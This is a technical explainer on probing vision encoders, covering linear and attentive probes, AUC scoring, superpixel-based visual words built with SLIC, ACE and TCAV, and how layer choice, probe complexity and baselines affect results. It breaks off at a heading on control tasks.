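# Probing vision encoders for semantic knowledge, complexity and consistency

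## Vision encoders and the idea of probing them

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers). Image search compares these vectors, classifiers use them to sort photographs, and most chatbots that accept pictures feed them to a language model. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number represents, and a person can't interpret the numbers just by looking at them.

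Probing is an indirect way of finding out what information an encoder's vectors contain. A researcher collects images with known labels, such as "contains a dog" and "contains no dog", runs them through the encoder, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vectors alone. If the classifier also labels new images correctly, the vectors contain information about dogs in a form that a simple program can extract.

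### What goes in and what comes out

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. SigLIP, a family of encoders that Google published in 2023, takes images of at least 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. According to the model card in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), the smallest encoder outputs 768 numbers and the largest 1,152. These encoders have to discard some of the information in an image, and probing is largely a way to find out what they keep. An image's representation is the vector or vectors that an encoder produces for it, at its output or at an inner layer.

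Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares called patches and carry a separate vector for each patch through the layers. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used patches 14 pixels wide in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, so a 224-pixel image became 16 × 16 = 256 patch vectors. Older encoders are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ResNet-50, the convolutional network used in the first visual probing studies, ends in a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the grid gives a single vector of 2,048 numbers.

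Some new vision-language models (language models that receive images) do not start from a separately trained encoder. Kimi K3 trains its encoder together with the language model, and a few others have no encoder and feed image patches directly into the language model. Brown and colleagues compared these designs using equal amounts of compute. In one comparison, the model without an encoder averaged 39.0% on questions about images, against 44.4% for a model whose encoder was trained with the language model.

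### How encoders are trained

The oldest method of training vision encoders uses class labels. The standard ResNet-50 was trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Labels cost money, and much of the field's effort since 2019 has gone into self-supervised training, which doesn't need them.

Contrastive learning, one self-supervised method, trains an encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered views of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured versions, and dissimilar vectors for different photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which takes the different photographs from the same large training batch. MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), takes them from a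 queue of earlier images, which it encodes with a second, slowly changing copy of the network.

Self-distillation does not push the vectors of different images apart. In BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), one network predicts the vector that a second network gives to another view of the same image. DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), applies a related scheme to vision transformers. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) describes SwAV, a clustering method that assigns each view to a set of learned prototypes and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view.

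*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) instead trains an encoder by reconstruction. Its masked autoencoder (MAE) hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to predict their pixels from the rest.

Finally, some encoders learn from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its own caption similar vectors. SigLIP does the same with a different loss function, which treats every pairing of an image with a text as a separate yes-or-no decision.

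The newest encoders combine these training tasks. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) adds caption writing, self-distillation and the prediction of hidden patches to the original matching task. The mixture matters for probing because each task rewards an encoder for keeping some kinds of information and discarding others. For example, training an encoder to produce similar vectors for two recoloured copies of a photograph encourages it to discard colour.

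### What a probe is

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a formal definition of probing, adapted here to images. Let f be a trained encoder, x an image, f(x) its representation and z a labelled property of the image. A probe is a classifier g that predicts z from f(x). The encoder is frozen, meaning that training g does not change the weights in f. The researcher runs every image through f, stores the representations, trains g on some of them and scores it on the rest. Belinkov stresses that this score depends on g and the labelled images as well as on f.

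The usual choice for g is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. For a yes-or-no property and a representation h = f(x), logistic regression gives the probability of "yes" as

p = σ(w·h + c), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, c is a constant, and σ maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and c that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, fits this formula at each of the 32 blocks of a vision encoder to see where the presence of a worker or an excavator becomes readable. Before each fit, it averages the block's vectors across all positions in the image.

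Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, and training a dog probe produces w = (2, −1) and c = −0.5. For an image with h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the image as "dog". For an image with h = (0.2, 1.1), the sum is 0.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, so the probe classifies it as "no dog". The probe's decision boundary is the straight line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, with "dog" on one side and "no dog" on the other.

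Now suppose the dog pictures were those in which both numbers had the same sign. The two numbers would fully determine whether a picture showed a dog, but no straight line could separate the dog pictures from the rest, and a linear probe would do little better than guessing. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it on examples outside the probe's training set.

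Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a large enough set of random features also permits a linear readout, so a good probe score does not mean that the property is a prominent part of the representation. It also does not establish that any downstream program uses the information.

### Scoring a probe with AUC

Accuracy is a poor score when a property is rare. If 5% of the images contain a dog, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Many probing studies therefore report AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

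Suppose the probe gives two dog pictures scores of 0.88 and 0.55, and two pictures without dogs 0.62 and 0.23. Of the four possible pairs of a dog picture and a dogless one, the dog picture scores higher in all but one (0.55 against 0.62), so the AUC is 0.75. This does not mean that the probe labels 75% of images correctly. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so there is no cut-off to choose. Adding more dogless pictures of the same kind would not inflate it. For a property with several classes, researchers compute AUCs for each class against the others, or for pairs of classes, and average them.

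### From thermometers to a league table

Belinkov traces the first probing classifiers to 2015 studies of word vectors. In computer vision, the idea comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of an image network. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

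In ResNet-50, probes predicted the ImageNet class of held-out images with an error of 0.99 from raw pixels, 0.87 after the fourth block, 0.57 after the twelfth and 0.31 after the last. Information about the image cannot grow with depth, because each layer receives only what the previous layer passes on. Alain and Bengio explain the falling error by arguing that the network makes the information easier to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code, which contains the same information but which nobody could interpret quickly enough to escape the lion.

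They also found that probes could expose faults in a network. They trained a network that was deliberately too deep, with a shortcut past its first half. The training error fell as expected, but the probes showed that the first half was contributing nothing. They noted in passing that a probe's labels need not be the classes on which the network was trained.

For some years, researchers mostly probed vision encoders for image classes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes how the linear probe became a way to rank encoders. The procedure hardly varies. In the typical version given in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026), researchers compute frozen representations for ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, train one linear layer with 1,000 outputs, and report how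 often its top prediction is correct. The probing literature calls this figure target accuracy. SimCLR reached 76.5% in 2020, matching a ResNet-50 trained on the labels, and DINO reached 80.1% a year later. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues reported that self-supervised encoders had reached the same plateau as other encoders.

Target accuracy is itself a probe score, but it measures only how well a probe can identify which of 1,000 classes a photograph belongs to. It doesn't measure what the encoder captures about the other things in the picture or how they are arranged, and two encoders can reach the same accuracy in different ways. On the plateau, it also no longer distinguishes between good encoders. Siméoni and colleagues found that encoders whose target accuracy hardly differed could still differ greatly on tasks that depend on individual patches, such as outlining objects.

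More direct evidence shows that an encoder's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works in a vision-language model. As Brown and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder for longer, its target accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the vision-language models built on it answered questions about images best after the shortest training. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) likewise found that a larger vision transformer beat a smaller one on linear probes but did worse inside a vision-language model. It attributes this to training that favours the overall category at the expense of where things are.

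*Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing* (Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021), the founding study of visual probing, made a similar claim about four encoders. SwAV had a target accuracy of 75.3% and MoCo only 60.6%, yet probes for the presence of 100 recurring kinds of image region averaged an AUC of 0.761 on SwAV and 0.790 on MoCo. In the extended study, *Visual Probing* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2021), which used 50 kinds of region, SwAV was slightly ahead, at 0.802 to 0.793. Four encoders are too few to show whether target accuracy and probe AUC correlate, but in both studies a gap of almost 15 points in accuracy came with very little difference in AUC.

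### The tests that came from language

Researchers working on text had already met this problem. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied encoders that turn a sentence into a vector. People judged these encoders by practical tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but a program can do well on some of those tasks by checking for words like "not". Conneau and colleagues instead gathered ten simple tests, each for a single property. The sentences were 5 to 28 words long and came from a corpus of books. Each test had 100,000 training examples and equal numbers in every class. Three of the ten tests matter most for vision.

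- Word content: the authors picked 1,000 words of middling frequency and chose sentences that contain exactly one of them. The probe must name the word.
- Sentence length: the probe must place the sentence in one of six ranges by its number of words.
- Semantic odd man out: in some sentences the authors replaced a random noun or verb with another, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the book had "ploy". The new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the old pairs, so a rare pair does not give the swap away. The probe must tell altered sentences from intact ones.

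The results below are percentage accuracies from probes with one non-linear step. The four encoders in the middle rows share one design, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions.

| Representation | Word content | Sentence length | Odd man out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 91.6 | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| Encoder without training | 88.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Trained to reproduce the sentence | 17.5 | 99.1 | 73.4 |
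| Trained to translate into French | 58.3 | 80.1 | 73.2 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 87.3 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
| Human estimate | 100 | 100 | 81.2 |

The encoder trained to reproduce its input must hold the words in its vector in some form, yet the probe identified the right word only 17.5% of the time. This is the graph-paper problem again, on real data. On the odd-man-out test, training to reproduce or translate sentences gave no improvement over the untrained network. The encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on the practical tasks but fell behind the translation encoders on most of the ten tests. Ranking sentence encoders by usefulness therefore gave a different order from ranking them by the properties they recorded, and the same was later true of image encoders.

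These tests are hard to carry over to vision because the labels are hard to define. Word content needs a vocabulary, sentence length needs units to count, and odd man out needs a unit to swap. Text already has all of these, since spaces separate the words and the same word appears in thousands of sentences. An image is a continuous signal with no such divisions. Software can cut it into regions of similar pixels, but, as Oleszkiewicz and colleagues point out, the regions of one photograph do not recur in the next. Researchers therefore had to invent visual words before they could ask which ones an image contains.

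## Dividing images into units that work like words

The idea of a visual word is older than visual probing. Sivic and Zisserman, in *Video Google* (2003), wanted to search a feature film for an object as quickly as a search engine finds a word in web pages. Their program picked out about 1,600 small regions in a typical video frame, described each region with 128 numbers, and grouped regions with similar numbers into clusters. Each cluster served as a word, and an index listed the frames in which each word occurred.

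Basaj and colleagues adapted this idea to probing. They treated an image as a sentence and a cluster of similar regions from many images as a visual word. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues later revised the procedure and obtained a vocabulary of 50 visual words.

### Cutting an image into superpixels

The regions in both studies are superpixels, which are connected patches of pixels with similar colours. Software called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) finds them automatically. *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) introduced SLIC, and *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) says it is still widely used.

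SLIC is a variant of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of groups, k. K-means starts with k provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns every data point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 could be sorted into two groups, starting with centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the centre at 1 gets only the number 1, and the other centre gets the rest and moves to their average, 7.25. The number 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it changes groups in the second round. The centres then move to 1.5 and 9, and nothing changes after that.

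In SLIC the data points are pixels. Each has five numbers, three for colour and two for position. The centres start on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels, so cutting a 224 × 224 image into 50 superpixels puts them about 32 pixels apart. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance across the image in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. A high m gives compact, regular superpixels. A low m gives ragged ones that follow edges more closely.

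Suppose S is 32 and m is 10, the default. A brown pixel at the edge of a dog is 12 pixels from a centre in the grass, with a colour difference of 40. It is 28 pixels from a centre on the dog, with a colour difference of 5. The combined distances are about 40.2 and 10.1, so the pixel joins the dog's superpixel. Ten rounds are enough for most images. SLIC then reassigns any pixels cut off from their superpixel to a neighbouring one.

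The probing studies run SLIC three times on each image, to get 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. These settings come from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which used them to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures.

### From superpixels to concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to find the visual features that lead a classifier to put an image in a particular class, such as "police van". They used 50 training images per class, which gives about 7,250 superpixels at 145 per image. ACE places each superpixel on a plain grey background, scales it to the classifier's input size, and records the vector it produces at one of the classifier's inner layers. It treats superpixels with similar vectors as similar.

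The classifier used to make the visual words is GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet labels, and the vectors come from a middle layer called mixed4c. K-means sorts the superpixels of each class into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 superpixels nearest the centre of each cluster and removes clusters that are very small or come from only a few images. For example, many pieces of the same lawn in one photograph of a police van can form a tight cluster that has nothing to do with police vans in general.

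The surviving clusters are called concepts. With 25 clusters for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes there would be 25,000, and about 18,000 survive.

### From 18,000 concepts to 50 words

To reduce the number of concepts, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues ranked them by TCAV score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which estimates whether a concept pushes a classifier towards a class. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher runs striped images and random images through the network and trains a linear probe to distinguish their vectors from some layer. The probe's weights give a direction v pointing from "not striped" to "striped".

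The next step is to find out, for each zebra photograph x, whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If f(x) is the photograph's vector at that layer and h is the zebra score as a function of the vector, the answer is the sign of

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, regardless of how large S(x) is. If stripes raise the zebra score in 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

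Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images produces some direction v. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and reject a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. TCAV and ACE remain in use. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the direction faster and finds similar explanations, including for GoogLeNet.

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues dropped the 12,000 concepts with the lowest TCAV scores and ran k-means again on the other 6,000, this time with k = 50. Each of the 50 clusters is a visual word and contains 120 concepts on average. This second clustering lets classes share words, so grass concepts from a dog class and a cattle class can end up in the same word. It can also merge duplicates, which ACE alone does not do. Ghorbani and colleagues found that ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts.

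In the 2021 version, Basaj and colleagues used 55 classes of animals, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and fruits. They kept the 100 concepts with the highest TCAV scores, with at least one for every class, and treated each concept as a separate word without merging any. Because the two vocabularies differ in size and in how their words were formed, scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

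### How a photograph gets its labels

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf on grass. SLIC cuts it into superpixels, one of which covers a patch of fur. GoogLeNet turns that superpixel into a vector at layer mixed4c. The program finds the nearest of the 6,000 concepts, perhaps a fur concept from a class of wolves. It then looks up which of the 50 words that concept belongs to, say word 12, and assigns that word to the superpixel. The 2021 version didn't need this lookup because every word was a single concept.

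The program repeats this for every superpixel in the photograph, producing a list of 50 yes-or-no labels. *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2022) uses the same vocabulary and writes the labels for image i as a vector z_i, where z_i[j] = 1 if at least one of the image's superpixels belongs to word j. A small tuft of grass therefore counts as much as a whole meadow, and the labels don't record where in the picture a word occurs. Since every superpixel is assigned to the nearest word, no region can be labeled "none of these".

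The encoder under test then receives the whole photograph, and 50 linear probes predict the 50 labels from its representation. A high score means that linear probes can decode from the representation much the same information that GoogLeNet used to sort the pieces.

Basaj and colleagues chose an outside network so that the words would not depend on any of the encoders they were comparing. If they had clustered superpixels by SwAV's vectors, for instance, SwAV would have had an unfair advantage, because the labels would have been based on similarity between its own vectors.

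### What people see in the words

A visual word is a cluster of vectors with no name. To find out what the words look like to people, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues used the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, which describes seeing as a series of increasingly rich representations. The "primal sketch" records changes in light, edges, colours and textures. The "2.5D sketch" mostly records two-dimensional shapes, and the "3D model" represents objects as solid.

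The researchers drew six features from this theory: brightness, colour, texture and lines from the primal sketch, shape from the 2.5D sketch, and form from the 3D model. Shape here means a flat outline, such as a circle, and form means a solid, such as a ball. Forty volunteers looked at 12 superpixels from each word and rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 7. The ratings covered only 20 of the 50 words.

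The 2022 study extended the survey to all 50 words with 97 volunteers, about 71% of whom were students or graduates of computer science and related fields. Because rating 50 words would be tedious, the researchers split them among four questionnaires. The volunteers rated colour and texture highest for a word whose superpixels looked like grass.

Researchers can use these ratings to test whether an encoder captures, for example, textured words better than words with a distinctive form. The ratings do not show that a word has a single meaning, because the volunteers rated how the superpixels looked, not whether they belonged together.

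Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts this way. Thirty people had to find the one image in six that did not belong, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% of participants on average gave the most common answer or a synonym. This is good evidence that ACE's concepts are coherent, but each came from a single class. A visual word that combines 120 concepts from many classes could be much less coherent.

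### How far the analogy holds

Superpixel boundaries are less reliable than the spaces between words. SLIC groups pixels only by colour and position, so it can split a spotted dog into pieces or put part of a white dog in the same superpixel as the snow behind it. Achanta and colleagues measured how far superpixels spill over the outlines that people draw around regions. With about 500 superpixels per image, the superpixels needed to cover the regions contained 19% more pixels than the regions. That was the best result among the methods they compared, but visual words come from images divided into only 15 to 80 superpixels, which are much larger and can spill further over real boundaries.

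Later work found further problems with ACE's clusters. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) reports that background regions and outliers disturbed the k-means step, and that even the best run of ACE found about ten valid concepts on average, of which only half were meaningful. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) criticise superpixels for introducing artefacts at their boundaries and breaking concepts into fragments. They also found that ACE's concepts reflect a classifier's decisions less faithfully than concepts from methods that directly decompose the classifier's inner vectors. When the clusters serve only as labels for testing other encoders, faithfulness matters less, but meaningless clusters matter more because a low probe score may reflect a bad label rather than a gap in the encoder's representation.

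GoogLeNet's biases are harder to deal with, because they enter the labels twice. First, the network determines which superpixels count as similar. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that what is similar to a network may not be similar to a person. They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network they studied, Inception-V3, still classified more than 80% of these images correctly, in line with other evidence that convolutional networks rely heavily on local texture. If GoogLeNet sorts superpixels mainly by texture, an encoder that organises images by shape could score lower even if it encodes just as much about their contents.

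Second, the TCAV filter keeps the concepts that help GoogLeNet predict ImageNet classes, which are not always the things a person would mention. In Inception-V3, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected. The asphalt under a police van had little importance, so a filtered vocabulary tends to leave such things out, even though a person describing the scene might well mention the road. The filter also ties the probe's labels to the same ImageNet classes that define target accuracy, although the new tests were meant to measure something else.

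Using an outside network to define the units prevents any encoder from being tested on units it defined itself. But an encoder whose measure of similarity resembles GoogLeNet's still has an advantage. The comparison is probably fairest among the four encoders in the original studies, which were all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Its fairness is more doubtful for a vision transformer trained on captions.

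The small vocabulary is another weak point. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues settled on 50 words partly to keep the user study manageable. Sivic and Zisserman used about 16,000 clusters of two types, and chose the numbers that gave the best search results on film frames they had matched by hand. With only 50 words to cover ImageNet, each word has to be broad, so a probe that detects one may be detecting something as general as "green and rough".

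Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, tested whether another kind of unit, the image token, behaves like a word. Some image generators and vision-language models convert an image into a grid of these tokens, each chosen from a learned list of 1,024 to 16,384 symbols. In text, a few words are very common, most are rare, and new ones keep appearing. Image tokens occurred much more evenly, and almost the whole list had appeared after 100 images. A standard compression method shortened text by 35% but token sequences by only 3%, which suggests that images don't reuse tokens the way text reuses words. Tokens matched parts of objects better than whole objects, but even for parts the match was right at most 7% of the time.

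Clusters of superpixels might do better than tokens on a fixed grid. Still, a 50-word vocabulary cannot have the long tail of rare words found in real languages, and the yes-or-no labels don't record word order, which matters a great deal in a sentence. The analogy is most useful for making many labels with little effort. It gives little reason to expect results about sentences to carry over to images.

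People can also label images directly, as they did for SPIN, a dataset that Chan and colleagues used, which has labels for objects, their parts and the parts of those parts. These labels have clear meanings but take a lot of work to produce. Classifiers trained for a specific task, such as recognising scenes, can label large collections automatically, but their mistakes carry over into the labels. Language models can list properties that a photograph may not show, such as whether an animal is dangerous.

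## Choosing the layer, the classifier and the baselines

Two researchers can probe the same frozen encoder for the same property and reach opposite conclusions. Their results depend on which of the encoder's vectors they give the probe, what kind of classifier they use, which baseline they compare the score with, and which images they hold out for testing.

### From hundreds of vectors to one

A vision transformer ends with one vector per patch, but a linear probe needs a single vector for the whole image. Many encoders provide one. They carry an extra vector, called the CLS token, through the layers alongside the patches, and training turns it into a summary of the image. A researcher can also simply average the patch vectors, or train a small attention step that computes a weighted average. In its simplest form, the attention step learns one vector q and gives patch i, with vector x_i,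 the weight

α_i = e^(x_i·q/T) / Σ_j e^(x_j·q/T).

The weights add up to 1, and T sets how sharply they concentrate on the highest-scoring patches. The probe receives the weighted sum Σ α_i x_i. If q is zero, every patch has the same weight and the probe receives the plain average.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, showed how much this choice can matter. They drew a small circle or triangle in red, yellow or purple on a white canvas and scattered 10 to 50 other objects around it. Some of these had the target's colour and some had its shape, but none had both. A small classifier had to identify the target's colour and shape, out of six possible combinations, from the vectors of a frozen SigLIP encoder.

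When the target was alone on the canvas, the classifier was right at least 99.6% of the time with any of the three kinds of vector. For the cluttered scenes, the researchers made altered copies in which the target swapped its colour or shape with another object. This changes the right answer but not the number of objects of each colour or shape. The classifier got credit only if it was right about both the original and the copy, which guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time. It scored 3.2% with the summary vector, 3.5% with averaged patches and 93.5% with trained attention. When the researchers supplied the target's location and averaged only the patches there, it scored 99.3%.

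SigLIP's patch vectors contained information about which colour belonged to which shape, but the summary vector lost it. A researcher who had tried only the summary vector would have wrongly concluded that SigLIP does not record this information. Averaging dilutes it. If a change to the target affects M of N patches, the average moves by only M/N of the typical change in those patches. Here the target was as wide as one patch, so it could touch at most 4 of the 729 patches, or about 0.5%. Every other object on the canvas also affects the average.

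The effect was smaller in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as the upper and the lower animal, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Accuracy was 4.3% with averaged patches, 17.0% with attention guided by the question, and 33.0% with the patches at the known location. They think even the best score was low largely because the colour labels were noisy.

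Small objects in clutter are a hard case. When the task is to name a photograph's main subject, the loss depends on how the encoder was trained. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares ordinary linear probes with attention probes on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives some of the paper's accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Attention probe |
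|---|---|---|
| DiT (an image generator) | 32.7 | 57.0 |
| MAE, base size | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| DINO | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| CAPI (predicts hidden patches) | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| DINOv3 | 86.6 | 87.1 |

With attentive probes instead of linear ones, MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP. MAE and CAPI learn by predicting individual patches, so their training doesn't push them to collect information about the whole image in one vector. A ranking based on linear probes therefore partly reflects how well each encoder summarises the image.

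An attention probe's extra weights can't explain its whole gain. For MAE, it has 1.4 million weights to train against 0.8 million, but a smaller attention probe with just over 200,000 still reached 70.3%.

### Which layer to read

Most researchers probe the final layer. Vision-language models usually read a single late layer too, commonly the second-to-last, according to *Seeing Before Answering* (2026).

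In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) froze a large encoder that Meta had trained to match images and videos with captions, and tried its 50 layers as the input for a range of tasks. Tracking points through a video worked best from layer 32, detecting objects and estimating depth from around layer 40, and answering questions about images from layer 47. On most tasks, performance fell quickly between the best layer and the last. Testing only the last layer would have made the encoder look poor at tasks where its inner layers matched the best specialised encoders.

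Bolya and colleagues found part of the reason in the attention patterns. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings. From layer 33, a few background patches start to collect information about the whole image, and all the other patches attend to them. This helps with recognising what a picture shows but not with tracking, which here relied on matching patches directly. The researchers think the last layers mostly convert general information into the single vector that training compares with a caption.

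Their decoders were mostly much more powerful than a linear probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) used only linear probes, nearly 90,000 of them, on 15 vision transformers and 18 image collections. The probes read eight positions inside each block, including its output. In models with 307 million parameters, the best position beat the final output by an average of 4.4 percentage points for encoders trained on class labels, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.7 for DINOv3 and 1.8 for AIMv2, which learns by step-by-step prediction. These are upper limits, because the researchers picked each best position by its test score. Changing only the layer and still reading block outputs recovered about a third of the possible gain.

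The best position was usually an activation in the middle of a block's feedforward network, where the vector is typically several times longer than at the block's output. A longer vector gives a linear probe more weights, which could inflate its score. However, the position just before the activation has an equally long vector and was best in fewer than one case in ten, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

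How much the layer matters also depends on the images. For DINOv2, the best position gained 0.1 points on photographs of flowers and 8.4 on quick doodles, which look much less like typical training photographs. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested networks on a different kind of image from the one they were trained on. Inner layers beat the last one by up to 16.8 points in ResNets, but by at most 1.3 in vision transformers. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found that a vision transformer's final layer was best once they had retrained the model on the images in question.

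These studies mostly measure how well a probe can name categories, which may depend on meaning or on simpler visual cues. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) separated the two by using images of written words. Encoders of about a billion parameters were probed for a word's letters, its part of speech and its meaning, such as whether it names an animal or a tool. In CLIP, letters became readable in the early layers, parts of speech were most readable in the middle, and meaning was most readable about 90% of the way through. In DINO and MAE encoders of the same size, meaning was barely readable at any depth. Images of words are an unusual test, but the CLIP result fits the other studies, in which semantic information tends to be easiest to read late in the network, though often a little before the end.

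Choosing the layer with the highest test score tends to overstate the probe's accuracy. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of 50 layers, and the researcher tests it on 1,000 images. Each measured score would typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 50 scores would be about 83%. Real layers make overlapping errors, so the inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of images and reporting its score on another avoids this problem.

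### How powerful the classifier should be

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For example, a large neural network used as a probe on raw pixels would learn to recognise dogs if it had enough labelled photographs. Its score would reflect its own training, since no encoder was involved.

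Researchers prefer linear probes because these can only take a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, so the encoder must already have computed most of what the classification needs. But even a linear probe can memorise. With vectors of 768 numbers, it can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 769 training images, unless the vectors have an unusual arrangement, such as three on one line. Its score on those images is then no evidence that the encoder represents the property being probed.

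Belinkov reviews an argument for the opposite policy. The most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains about a property. This is correct, but by that measure the raw pixels would do at least as well as any encoder's output. A limited probe instead measures how easy the encoder has made the information to use.

A more practical objection is that linear probes miss information stored in another form, as in the earlier example of dog pictures whose two numbers have the same sign. Some training methods give an encoder no reason to arrange information linearly. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that the developers of V-JEPA, a family of video encoders, suggested this to explain why an attention probe scored 17% higher on videos of human actions. A low linear score therefore shows only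 that the information is not linearly decodable from the vector the probe received.

One compromise is to report several probes, from simple to complex. Belinkov notes that a few studies ranked representations in much the same order with simple and complex probes, and Uselis and Oh reached similar conclusions about layers when they used non-linear probes. Another compromise is to measure how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs great complexity to reach a high score then gets less credit than one that reaches it easily.

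### What to compare the score with

The lowest baseline is the score from always choosing the most common class. It differs between tests, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Karki and colleagues therefore report the share of the possible improvement over chance:

(accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

By this measure, 70% accuracy on a balanced four-class test is as good as 80% on a balanced two-class test, since both are 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

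A probe that beats chance does not show that the encoder learned anything. An untrained network with random weights still transmits much of its input, and a probe can use that information. This is how an untrained encoder in Conneau and colleagues' sentence tests could match trained ones at spotting the odd man out. Similarly, suppose a probe for grass in images reaches an AUC of 0.80 on a trained encoder and 0.77 on an untrained one of the same design. Most of the result then comes from something simple, perhaps the amount of green, and training contributed only 0.03.

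Sometimes a researcher can isolate the simple cue directly. For example, a probe could predict how many letters a word has from its width alone. Karki and colleagues replaced each word with a blank rectangle of matching width, probed the pictures of rectangles, and subtracted the resulting score from the score for words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

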